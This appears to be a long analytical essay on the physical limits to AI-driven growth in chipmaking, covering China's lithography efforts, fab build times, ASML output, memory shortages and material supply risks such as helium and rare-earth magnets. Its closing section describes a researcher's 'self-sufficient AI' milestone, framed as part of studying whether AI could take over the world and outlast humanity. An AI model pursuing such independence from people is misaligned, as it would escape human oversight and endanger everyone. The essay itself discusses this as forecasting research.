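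Their estimates conflict less with the 2028 and 2030 dates than they seem to. Making working chips on a prototype would be closer to the 2008 test chip than to ASML's commercial success in 2019. ASML took about seven years to go from prototype to test chip, while China's dates imply three to five. ASML then needed another 11 years to reach commercial success. If China made its first working chips between 2028 and 2030 and did the remaining work in half the time ASML took, it would reach mass production around 2034 to 2036. That would be very fast for a newcomer and close to the early end of Fouquet's range.

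### China's machines for older lithography

China's progress with older lithography also suggests optics are especially hard to copy. The simplest of these machines are dry, with only air between the lens and the wafer. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, says it controls the development and supply of their key components, including the optics. It also says its dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers, according to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026).

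Immersion machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. According to Potkin's source, the state-owned company Aishengna has started to make them in quantity with teams from SMEE and the start-up Yuliangsheng. The source also said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Sterling notes in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that Aishengna reportedly plans to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025.

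Even these machines may depend on foreign optics. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses lenses from Zeiss, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China has its own optics for dry machines but still uses German lenses in its leading immersion machine, and it hasn't yet matched Zeiss's mirrors for EUV.

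Lithography companies also learn from their customers. Sterling writes that ASML won the DUV market by steadily improving yield and speed over two decades. A Chinese supplier can't improve this way until a fab agrees to use its unproven machines. Huawei has been persuading fabs to do so, and export controls have helped by making foreign equipment less dependable. An analyst quoted in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. That seems plausible for DUV, but ASML is improving its machines too. Fouquet said the DUV machines ASML sells to China use a design from 2015, and that the company has gone through eight generations since.

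Chinese chipmakers can print some advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, but this slows production and causes more errors. Huawei is also redesigning its circuits to shorten the paths that signals take. The company forecasts that by 2031 this will give its chips a transistor density comparable to a 1.4-nanometre process, far beyond what its factories can print today. A partial substitute could be valuable even if it fell well short of that forecast.

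### What AI could learn from records and trials

AI would have advantages in this work. A fab's machines record far more data than its engineers can read, and AI could search all of it for the small changes behind a fall in yield. It could also question many experts about the same machine and follow up where their answers differed. By comparing photographs of working and non-working TEA lasers, it might well have noticed the short wire. AI could also use recordings like those from Shenzhen, though Reuters doesn't mention AI in its account of the project.

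However, records help only if they contain the answer. Even with every document about Fogbank, an AI would have needed a chemical analysis of the original ingredients. Companies rarely publish their failed runs, and ASML and TSMC guard their data closely. An AI working for a newcomer would therefore have to repeat many of the failures that an AI working for ASML could read about in two decades of records.

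Running more trials in parallel would help, but the trials need wafers. To tell whether a change raises yield from 80% to 81%, engineers need about 25,000 chips made with the change and 25,000 made without it, by the usual statistical standards and if chips fail independently. A wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest AI processors, so each version needs about 400 wafers. Measuring the width of printed lines or testing simple circuits can give an answer from far fewer wafers, and AI could probably learn more from such measurements than people do. But a process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps that might affect each other. No fab could test every pair, so somebody has to judge which ones to try.

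In an experiment by the equipment maker Lam Research, published in *Nature* in 2023, engineers and algorithms competed to find a recipe for etching a deep hole in a simulated process while spending the least on trials. Algorithms that started from scratch rarely beat the best engineer. Experienced engineers were better at finding roughly the right settings early on, and algorithms were better at fine tuning. When an algorithm took over from the best engineer partway through, the pair reached the target at about half the cost of the engineer working alone. Today's AI models draw on far more information than those algorithms did and might do much better in the early stage. The experiment also simulated only one step, so it is weak evidence about a whole production line.

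There is less evidence from working fabs. In October 2025, Samsung and the chip designer Nvidia announced that they would use more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to apply AI throughout Samsung's chipmaking. They reported a twentyfold speed-up in the calculations that correct a mask's pattern for optical distortion. A month earlier, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral, whose models it plans to use in research and operations. These plans suggest the industry expects AI to be useful, but the only measured gain is in computation. Neither announcement showed AI developing a manufacturing process and bringing it up to a good yield on its own.

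Parts also take time to make and test. Suppose each new set of mirrors takes nine months, and a newcomer needs eight rounds to get them right. That would take six years even if the design work between rounds were instant. If AI learned enough from each set to halve the number of rounds, it would save three years, far more than it could save by designing each set faster. The newcomer could also make several versions at once if it had enough polishing and measuring machines, which are also specialised equipment.

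Proving reliability also takes time. Running a source for 100 hours doesn't prove that it can run for a year, which is about 8,800 hours. A company could run 88 sources for 100 hours each and find many of the random faults, but it wouldn't learn much about slow wear or the gradual build-up of tin. Engineers can sometimes speed up wear by raising the power or temperature, as long as this doesn't cause faults that wouldn't occur in normal use. AI could help them design such tests, but it would need some long runs to check the results against.

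These obstacles matter much less if the companies that already have the know-how take part. In Arizona, TSMC had to send or train people for each job. An AI that had learned to run its production lines could advise staff at every new fab from the first day. This makes it more plausible that established firms could use AI to cut start-up periods to about a third of their usual length, as Binder assumes, at least for the part spent on training and finding faults. But TSMC took more than three years to get from the start of construction in Arizona to production, and spent much of that time putting up the building and installing machines.

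Developers could also spread an AI model's know-how without putting it into words. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly among people because each learner has to practise. If a model learned to keep a tin source running, its developer could copy it for every similar source within hours, even if the model were no better than a person at explaining how it did so. Each copy would still have to adjust to the quirks of its own machine, and the first model would need a working source to practise on.

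## How quickly chip factories and their machines can multiply

Even if an AI developer could copy chipmaking know-how to a new fab within hours, someone would still have to build the fab and fill it with machines. Forecasts of rapid progress depend on how long this takes. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, computing power grows a thousandfold over a decade. In Binder's forecast, all of automated industry doubles in about a year.

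An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of leading-edge chipmaking capacity only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. He thinks capable humanoid robots would hardly change the result.

### The years before a new fab pays off

The engineer says a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion, most of it for machines. The durations below are also his. Part of each step takes a fixed time, and spending more to add capacity could shorten the rest.

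| Step | Typical time | Fixed time | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting up the building | 2 to 4 years | Concrete hardening, and work that has to follow other work | Construction crews, cranes, prefabricated parts |
| Waiting for an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months from order | Part of the polishing and testing | Places in ASML's production queue |
| Assembling and installing the machine | 7 to 9 months | Calibration and some long test runs | Assembly halls and installation teams |
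| Getting one wafer through the fab | Months | Time inside each machine | Time spent waiting for a free machine |
| Raising the yield | 1 to 2 years | At least one wafer's journey for each full round of learning | Number of trials in each round |

Chipmakers can order machines before the building is finished, so the wait for machines can overlap with construction. Construction still takes two to four years and yield work another one to two, for a total of three to six years. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, gave a similar estimate in March 2026. He said that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years and that building takes equally long in any country, according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026).

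Most of the construction time depends on how many people and machines can work on the site at once, and in what order, so less of it is fixed than it may seem. The engineer mentions that concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, but builders carry on with other work in the meantime, and a month is a small part of a project that lasts years.

Some of a wafer's journey is also a capacity problem. A wafer that needs 1,000 steps and takes three months gets through about 11 steps a day, and it spends much of the time in between waiting for a free machine. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a wafer spends at a machine, including the wait, is:

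T = t/(1 − u)

Here t is the processing time and u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. A wafer spends ten times the processing time at a machine that is busy 90% of the time, but only twice the processing time at one that is busy 50% of the time. Real fabs have several machines of each kind and schedule them carefully, so their queues are shorter than this. But a company in a hurry could finish wafers sooner by leaving expensive machines idle more often.

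The time a wafer takes to process matters because engineers improve yield in rounds. If it takes three months, engineers who wait for finished chips before deciding what to change can complete only six rounds in 18 months. Halving the processing time would fit those six rounds into nine months. Engineers can also learn from partly finished wafers and run many trials in parallel. AI could make each round more informative, but the wafers would still take time to process.

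### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The 14% baseline comes from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and covers processes of 7 nanometres and below. The engineer thinks AI would make this growth 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years. This would make little practical difference, as a comparison with faster rates shows.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity after 10 years |
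|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5.3 years | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 16.8% | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.7 times |
| 18.2% | 4.1 years | 1.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.2 times | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 8 times | 1,024 times |

He expects AI to be very useful inside a fab, where it could find the causes of defects, plan layout and logistics, do engineers' desk work and train technicians faster. The remaining limits are physical, since ASML and its suppliers can't quickly make more EUV machines, new processes need trial wafers, and construction and testing take time.

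He thinks robots would add little because leading-edge fabs already run almost automatically. People mainly maintain and repair the equipment, and a new technician can start after 8 to 10 weeks of training, though full qualification takes up to two years. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them with such work. His argument is convincing for running a fab, but extra robots may be most useful elsewhere, such as at the construction site or in the factories of ASML's suppliers, which he discusses much less.

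He also argues that simulation can't yet replace trial wafers. A small change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and several causes can produce the same defect. Some faults appear only when a fab processes about 1,000 wafers a day, so a few test wafers wouldn't reveal them. Quantum effects at the smallest sizes are hard to model. The fab's sensors also may not have recorded the signal that would explain a fault, in which case analyzing their data wouldn't reveal the cause.

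These are good reasons to doubt that simulation will replace trial wafers altogether. But he overstates what is needed when he says it would take an essentially perfect simulation of physics at the nanometre scale. A simulator that correctly ruled out half of the proposed changes would save many trials, even if it missed many faults.

The engineer lists several things that would change his mind:

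- AI accurately predicts yields without trial wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Somebody finds a way to make concrete reach full strength in hours.
- AI discovers a way to print fine patterns without EUV, and manufacturers can scale it up quickly.
- History turns out to contain cases in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical industry.

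The ASML test is the most useful because anyone can follow it from year to year. The concrete test matters least because the concrete's hardening takes up little of the schedule.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks but much less sure what such an AI could do. He says his estimate of 20% to 30% is ultimately a guess, based on his own experience and on reading about how long fabs take to expand. He doesn't calculate it from how long each step takes, and companies keep much of the data he would need secret. The estimate is therefore an informed opinion, and the second digit in 16.8% or 18.2% means very little.

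### Where this clashes with a yearly doubling

Part of the disagreement with Binder is about timing. His estimate covers two to three years, and most fabs started today wouldn't produce much by then. Any extra capacity would have to come from fabs already under construction or from better use of existing ones. His estimate could be right for those years and still be far too low for later years.

Chipmakers can keep growing despite long building times by starting more fabs, but this makes fast growth expensive. If demand doubles every year and a fab takes four years to build, the market will be 16 times as large when the fab opens as when work began. Builders would have to start 16 times as much capacity as the market needed at the time, and that investment would produce nothing for years.

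In the simple one-good economy used earlier to explain Binder's method, a two-year building lag raised the doubling time from 0.9 years to 2.0, and a four-year lag would raise it to 2.9. The relevant lag is the average time that investment sits unused. In a fab this is shorter than the whole project, because the machines make up most of the cost and arrive late. Even so, doubling leading-edge fabs every year looks infeasible unless companies can build and start them up much faster than they do now.

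Under Binder's assumptions, a leading-edge fab would take one year to build instead of two to four, and improving its yield would take four to eight months instead of one to two years. Neither seems impossible, but no chipmaker has come close to doing both at the leading edge.

The two also disagree about suppliers. The engineer assumes that ASML and its suppliers expand at roughly their own pace while AI improves the fabs, whereas Binder assumes that robots multiply the suppliers' factories along with everything else. The engineer's assumption is reasonable for the first few years, when robots are still scarce. It is harder to defend over a decade, because making more mirrors mostly requires more polishing and measuring equipment, which can also be built. Binder's assumption works once every supplier is expanding, but his industry averages can't show how long the slowest supplier would take.

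### How fast ASML is expanding

ASML's customers want more machines than it can make, so its recent sales give some evidence of how quickly production can grow. The company recorded sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Of the 48 sold in 2025, 44 were low-NA machines, the standard type, and four were high-NA machines, which have different optics and print finer patterns.

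Early in 2026, ASML planned to deliver at least 60 low-NA machines that year and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) expected capacity of around 65 in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027, with perhaps another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

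In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even these increases wouldn't meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to do more, especially from 2028. Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

ASML's output of low-NA machines rises 48% in one year, from 44 to 65, without AGI or humanoid robots. Some of the increase may have come from capacity that ASML wasn't fully using in 2025. The planned increases of 30% are slower and fall well short of the engineer's test. To go from 65 machines to 200 in two years, ASML would have to raise output by about 75% a year.

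Chipmaking capacity depends on all the machines in use, not just the ones ASML makes in a given year. Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the end of 2025. Adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would bring the total to 560, growth of about 23% a year. Doubling the original 300 in one year would take 300 new machines, nearly five times ASML's 2026 output, and doubling again the next year would take another 600.

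New machines are also faster than old ones. ASML's current model processes 230 wafers an hour, and a version due in early 2027 will process up to 260, according to Tom's Hardware. An earlier model processed 160, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. If the 300 existing machines averaged 160 wafers an hour and all the new ones averaged 230, total printing capacity would grow by about 31% a year through 2028.

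This is well above the engineer's 18.2%, but the two figures measure slightly different things. SEMI counts wafers, and the newest chips need more EUV exposures per wafer. Memory makers are also using more EUV, which leaves fewer machines for processors. Still, ASML's plans suggest that leading-edge capacity could grow faster than 14% a year without help from AGI, so the engineer's baseline may be too low.

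Upgrades are the quickest way to get more from the machines chipmakers already own. In a July interview, ASML (2026) said that many of its upgrades are largely software, so they take up little machine time and raise output immediately. AI could plausibly speed up this kind of improvement because nothing new has to be built. Hardware changes take longer. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source but doesn't expect it to bring machines to about 330 wafers an hour until 2031, according to MarketBeat.

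More orders alone won't make ASML expand much faster. By July it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. It also has thousands of suppliers, and it can't ship a machine if any essential part is missing. New chipmakers join the same queue for machines. ASML's plans already allow for Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

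### The memory shortage

Memory chips are a useful comparison because several experienced companies make them, so the shortage doesn't depend on a single supplier. Rising prices have also given those companies a strong incentive to expand. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner expected the combined price of working memory (DRAM) and solid-state drives to rise 130% by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

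The same article reports Chey's estimate that the industry's supply of wafers was more than 20% below demand. SK Hynix planned to start construction in April 2026 on a $13 billion plant for packaging and testing high-bandwidth memory, and to finish it at the end of 2027. Samsung and Micron each expected a new memory plant to begin production in 2028.

In August, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said he expected the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030. He was speaking at the ground-breaking for a plant in Indiana that he said would make the state an important producer of high-bandwidth memory by 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Memory sellers gain when customers fear a long shortage, because those customers sign longer contracts and accept higher prices. But the dates of the new plants make a shortage until at least 2028 quite believable.

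A lack of money doesn't explain the slow response. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in the whole year, about half of that quarter's profit and up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. It also planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on its stake in another memory maker, Kioxia.

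SK Hynix may be spending as fast as builders and equipment makers can use the money, or it may be holding back because new plants could open just as demand falls. Its shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI companies would cut their spending. But Kwak, its chief executive, has said he sees little risk of oversupply, according to TMTPost's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*.

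Both explanations are probably partly right. Customers can't make a plant open next month, but they can reduce suppliers' financial risk from a glut by committing to buy in advance. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. If AI companies were certain they would need the memory, they could take on more of the risk, and suppliers might then expand faster. Binder's imaginary planner doesn't face this risk because it always knows what every industry will need.

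The shortage has also shown that switching existing capacity to a different product is much quicker than building more. Memory makers shifted production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory for AI, which left less memory for phones and computers. Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4%.

The supply of AI chips can therefore grow faster than total chip production, at least for a while. Suppose AI's share of leading-edge capacity doubles from a quarter to a half over three years, while total capacity grows by 14% a year. AI's supply would nearly triple, while total capacity would grow by 48%. AI's share could then double only once more, and after that its supply could grow no faster than total capacity.

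### Getting more out of existing chips

AI companies can also do more with the chips they have. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room for progress remains in terms of effective compute, which counts better software as extra hardware. For example, a program that does the same job with half the computation counts as a doubling of the chips. Forethought describes the note as rough research, and its estimates are upper limits, with no dates for when they might be reached.

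| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology of the current kind | About 200-fold |
| Chip technology close to the limits of physics | About a million-fold in all |
| Chip production using energy captured on Earth | About 300,000-fold |

Forethought bases its software figure on human learning. It estimates that a lifetime of human learning involves about 10^24 operations and assumes that training a future model, GPT-6, would involve about 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought then multiplies this by between ten thousand and ten billion, because an AI could have better training data than people and needn't share the brain's biological constraints. The result is between a billion and a million billion, with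 a trillion in the middle of that range on a scale of powers of ten.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information limits how efficient chips can become. It allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, or 3 × 10^19 operations per joule at roughly ten erasures per operation, compared with about 10^13 when Forethought wrote the note. Available energy limits chip production. AI chips used at most 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks their share could rise about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today, so together these factors would allow a 300,000-fold increase in the energy used by AI chips.

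The physics behind the chip estimate is fairly solid, although nobody knows how to build chips close to the physical limit. The software estimate is much weaker. It depends on whether an operation in a computer is equivalent to one in a brain, and its upper and lower ends differ by a factor of a million.

However, software can matter more than new fabs in the near future with far less than a trillion-fold improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that better algorithms multiply AI's research effort about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, one year of better algorithms has the same effect as seven years of 14% annual growth in chipmaking capacity, and a trillion-fold improvement would take 30 years. Companies can also install new software on every chip they own within days.

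Software may not keep improving this quickly if the chip supply stops growing. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on the same chips that serve customers, and they can see the value of some improvements only in very large training runs. If software progress depends heavily on running more experiments, a chip shortage would slow it too.

Better chip technology only partly gets around the limits on fabs. A fab still has to make each new design, which takes months even when it has spare capacity. Many of the larger gains would also need new manufacturing processes, each requiring one to two years of work to improve yield.

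Efficient software also can't replace the chips inside robots, cars and laboratory instruments, because each new machine needs its own. Many of these machines could use older chips that don't require EUV, but someone would still have to build enough fabs to make them.

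## Materials, single-source suppliers and a supply chain run without people

A fab that has its building, machines and staff still needs a steady supply of very pure materials. In Binder's calculation, even much costlier ore hardly slows growth. But some materials used to make chips come from a single-source supplier, a firm or region that provides nearly all of an input and whose output others can't quickly replace. A chipmaker that lost one of these materials might have to stop production, even if the material was cheap.

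| Material | Use in chipmaking | Main source | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | North Carolina, perhaps 70% to 90% | Unusually clean deposits |
| Helium | Cooling wafers and keeping chambers clean | United States 43%, Qatar 33% | Plants that separate it from natural gas |
| Gallium | Chips for radio signals and power supplies | China, 99% | Extraction plants and skill |
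| Photoresist | Recording the pattern on the wafer | Japan, between half and 90% | Recipes and purification skill |
| Rare-earth magnets | Motors in chipmaking machines and robots | China, 94% | Refineries and magnet factories |

### Plenty in the ground, few places to refine it

Wafer makers melt silicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400°C and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they slice into wafers. The hot silicon dissolves a little of the crucible, so any metal in the quartz can end up in the chips. Quartz is one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, but the deposits around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, are unusually clean, and two companies there have long experience removing the remaining impurities. Estimates of their share of the high-purity quartz supply are rough because companies in this market disclose little. Chemists can also make very pure silica from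 silicon compounds, at a higher price. If Spruce Pine closed for good, wafers would cost more and might be scarce for several years, but the world wouldn't run out of silicon.

*Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, puts world helium production in 2025 at 190 million cubic metres and identified resources at about 40 billion, enough for some 200 years at that rate. However, only a few plants separate helium from natural gas. Companies drill for the gas rather than the helium, so a higher helium price does little to increase supply quickly.

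Gallium occurs in traces in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Many aluminium refineries could extract it if they installed the equipment, but few outside China do. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to USGS (2026). *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China has restricted exports of specialised extraction technology that other countries don't have. Anyone building a refinery elsewhere would therefore also have to develop some of the know-how.

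China's share of the rare earth supply chain rises at each step after mining. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China accounted for about 60% of the mining of rare earths used in magnets, 91% of the refining and 94% of the production of finished magnets. Refining is difficult because neighbouring rare earths behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so refiners pass a solution of them through hundreds of stages, each of which separates them only slightly.

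Photoresist consists mostly of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Its value comes from its recipe and purity. *The Geography of Compute*, an essay on how chipmaking became so concentrated, says roughly half of all photoresist comes from Japan, but widely quoted industry estimates are closer to 90%. The figures may differ because they count different grades, since Japanese firms are strongest in the most advanced ones.

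More mining would therefore do little to increase the supply of most of these materials. Robots could help build refineries, but somebody would also have to learn to run them.

### The helium shortage of 2026

In February 2026, the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and cut off about a third of the world's helium. In March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that produces that helium. The Qataris said restoring the complex to full operation would take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

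Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). But by mid-July, about five months after the strait closed, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

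The switch was quick partly because chipmakers had already approved American helium, so they didn't have to test an unfamiliar supplier first. Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide, says in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that chipmaking countries have traditionally had only two qualified sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon.

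Chipmakers could also afford to pay more for helium. They use about 38 million cubic metres a year, about a fifth of the world's supply. The base price in the United States was about $12 per cubic metre in 2025. Even at three times that price, their helium would cost about $1.4 billion a year, compared with chip sales of hundreds of billions.

Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, uses helium in hundreds of steps and would have to shut down without it. One of its three helium suppliers began rationing during a shortage, but Polar kept operating. SK Hynix said the shortage had almost no chance of affecting it. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any companies shutting their plants.

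Chipmakers can outbid other buyers for helium, which can slow medical research. A University of Chicago laboratory needs liquid helium to cool the magnets in instruments used to develop drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. When its supplier offered half the previous year's amount, the laboratory had to consider which machine to give up. It found a second supplier, which later warned that it was also about to run out.

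The United States hasn't replaced all of Qatar's helium. US exports rose by 70% after the war began. Measured from the 2025 level of 38 million cubic metres, that would add about 27 million a year, less than half of the 63 million Qatar had been producing. Some suppliers are drawing on gas stored in underground salt caverns, but those stores are limited, and new wells take years to bring to market. The US government, which had sold its helium reserve in 2024, put helium back on its list of critical materials in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). In the same article, the consultant Phil Kornbluth says the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. This seems optimistic if Ras Laffan needs three years of repairs, although it isn't clear how much damage the helium plants themselves suffered.

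### Export controls on gallium and magnets

China began requiring licences to export gallium in August 2023 and banned all gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. The price in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). American importers paid an average of about $580 a kilogram in 2025. China suspended the ban for one year in November 2025.

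The controls raised prices but seem to have had little effect on production. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, found that American industrial consumption of gallium and germanium, another metal under Chinese controls, didn't shrink, even though retail prices for the purest grades rose by more than 200%. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of the year, so buyers evidently found other routes. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* points to growing evidence that direct Chinese exports didn't meaningfully resume after the suspension. Stockpiles and indirect imports could explain why consumption held up, but neither is dependable for long.

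A shortage of magnets caused more disruption. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May, its magnet exports were down about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford shut its Chicago car plant for a week, and Elon Musk said the controls were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. Exports recovered by August because China granted more licences; developing a replacement would have taken far longer than four months.

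An earlier dispute gives a better idea of how long that takes. After China cut rare-earth exports in 2010, Honda and the Japanese company Daido Steel took until 2016 to develop and announce a magnet for hybrid cars that needed no heavy rare earths, the scarcest kind. The magnet still needed neodymium, so they had replaced only part of what they bought from China.

The price of a missing part is a poor guide to the cost of a shortage. *The Geography of Compute* estimates that carmakers lost around $210 billion in sales in the 2021 chip shortage. It attributes the shortage to a drought in Taiwan and a fire at a Japanese plant, though carmakers had also cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic. They had no chips in stock, and chipmakers had no spare capacity.

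### Qualifying a replacement

Before adopting a new material, a chipmaker has to qualify it, which means proving that chips made with it work, last and can be produced with a good yield. Engineers first test samples on a single process step, then run complete wafers and test the finished chips for reliability. Under a common industry standard, customers also get at least 90 days' notice of a major change.

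The reliability tests can't wait for chips to age naturally. Instead, engineers run the chips hot, and a formula converts the test into years of normal use:

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

A is how many times faster the chip ages, E is the energy needed to set off the fault, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times faster at 125°C. A 1,000-hour test (six weeks) therefore represents about nine years at 55°C. But the formula covers only faults that heat speeds up, and engineers may not know E for a new material until they have tested it at several temperatures.

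If complete wafers take three months, a material that passes the first time needs about seven and a half months for the wafers, the reliability test and the notice in sequence. Each failure that requires new wafers adds four and a half months. AI could reduce the number of failures and might detect early signs of wear before a test ended, but it couldn't shorten each round much.

Real cases have taken longer. In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. The Korean company Dongjin Semichem developed its own EUV resist, which reportedly passed Samsung's reliability tests in late 2021, almost two and a half years later. Korean chipmakers kept running in the meantime because Japan still granted licences and Samsung reportedly bought resist from a Japanese joint venture in Belgium.

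How much AI could help to find substitutes depends on the material. It has very few options for replacing helium, because it can't create another light, unreactive element. Helium conducts heat about three times as well as neon and eight times as well as argon. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better than helium but is flammable. Neon is too scarce, since by Goodin's figures the world produces about 0.8 million cubic metres of it a year, only 2% of the volume of helium that chipmakers use. It might also cost 10,000 times as much as helium, a physicist told Marketplace. Argon could replace helium where a machine only needs an unreactive atmosphere. For cooling, AI would probably be more useful in helping fabs to use less helium and recycle it.

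Magnets and photoresists leave much more room for search, because chemists can combine their ingredients in an enormous number of ways. In 2024, the British company Materials Nexus said it had used AI to screen 100 million compositions and had designed, made and tested a magnet without rare earths in three months. If so, it was far quicker than Honda and Daido, which needed six years. But this is the company's own account of a laboratory sample, and a motor magnet also has to stay strong when hot and be cheap to make in quantity. Engineers can sometimes avoid permanent magnets altogether by using induction motors, though these tend to be heavier for the same power, which is a drawback in a robot's arm.

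AI might be most valuable before a shortage begins. Chipmakers could switch to American helium within months because they had qualified it years earlier. If AI made it cheap to find alternatives and plan the qualification tests, chipmakers could keep several approved substitutes for every critical material.

### AI that could survive without people

So far, people have run the supply chain with help from AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has asked when AI could run all of it, from the mine to the chip. Her *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines the term as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. In January 2026, she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

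A self-sufficient AI system would have to repair its power supply and buildings constantly. At first it might make more copies of itself by improving its software, but eventually it would need to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build data centres. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

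Her definition requires the automation to be in place, so AI wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations, even if it were clever enough to run them. She doubts that physical bottlenecks or other obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. That seems short compared with the three to six years it takes to build a leading-edge fab and raise its yield, but she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by then.

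In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades a sector's automation by what would happen to the sector if people stopped working in it.

| Milestone | If people stopped working in the sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI and machines would still produce something, perhaps very slowly |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the AI stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Output would rise, because people had become a burden |

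Farming can't yet run even adequately without people. Removing the machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them to zero, because the machines need operators.

Cotra applies these grades to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, equipment makers and power stations. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, and that production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

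That leaves a lot of work for the final stage. Production is adequate only if every essential step is adequate. A supply chain that could do everything except make photoresist would stop printing chips once its stocks of photoresist ran out.

### A complete industry on the Moon

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center modelled an industry on the Moon, where anything that robots can't make locally has to arrive by rocket. Their paper, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), gives an idea of how small a complete industry could be.

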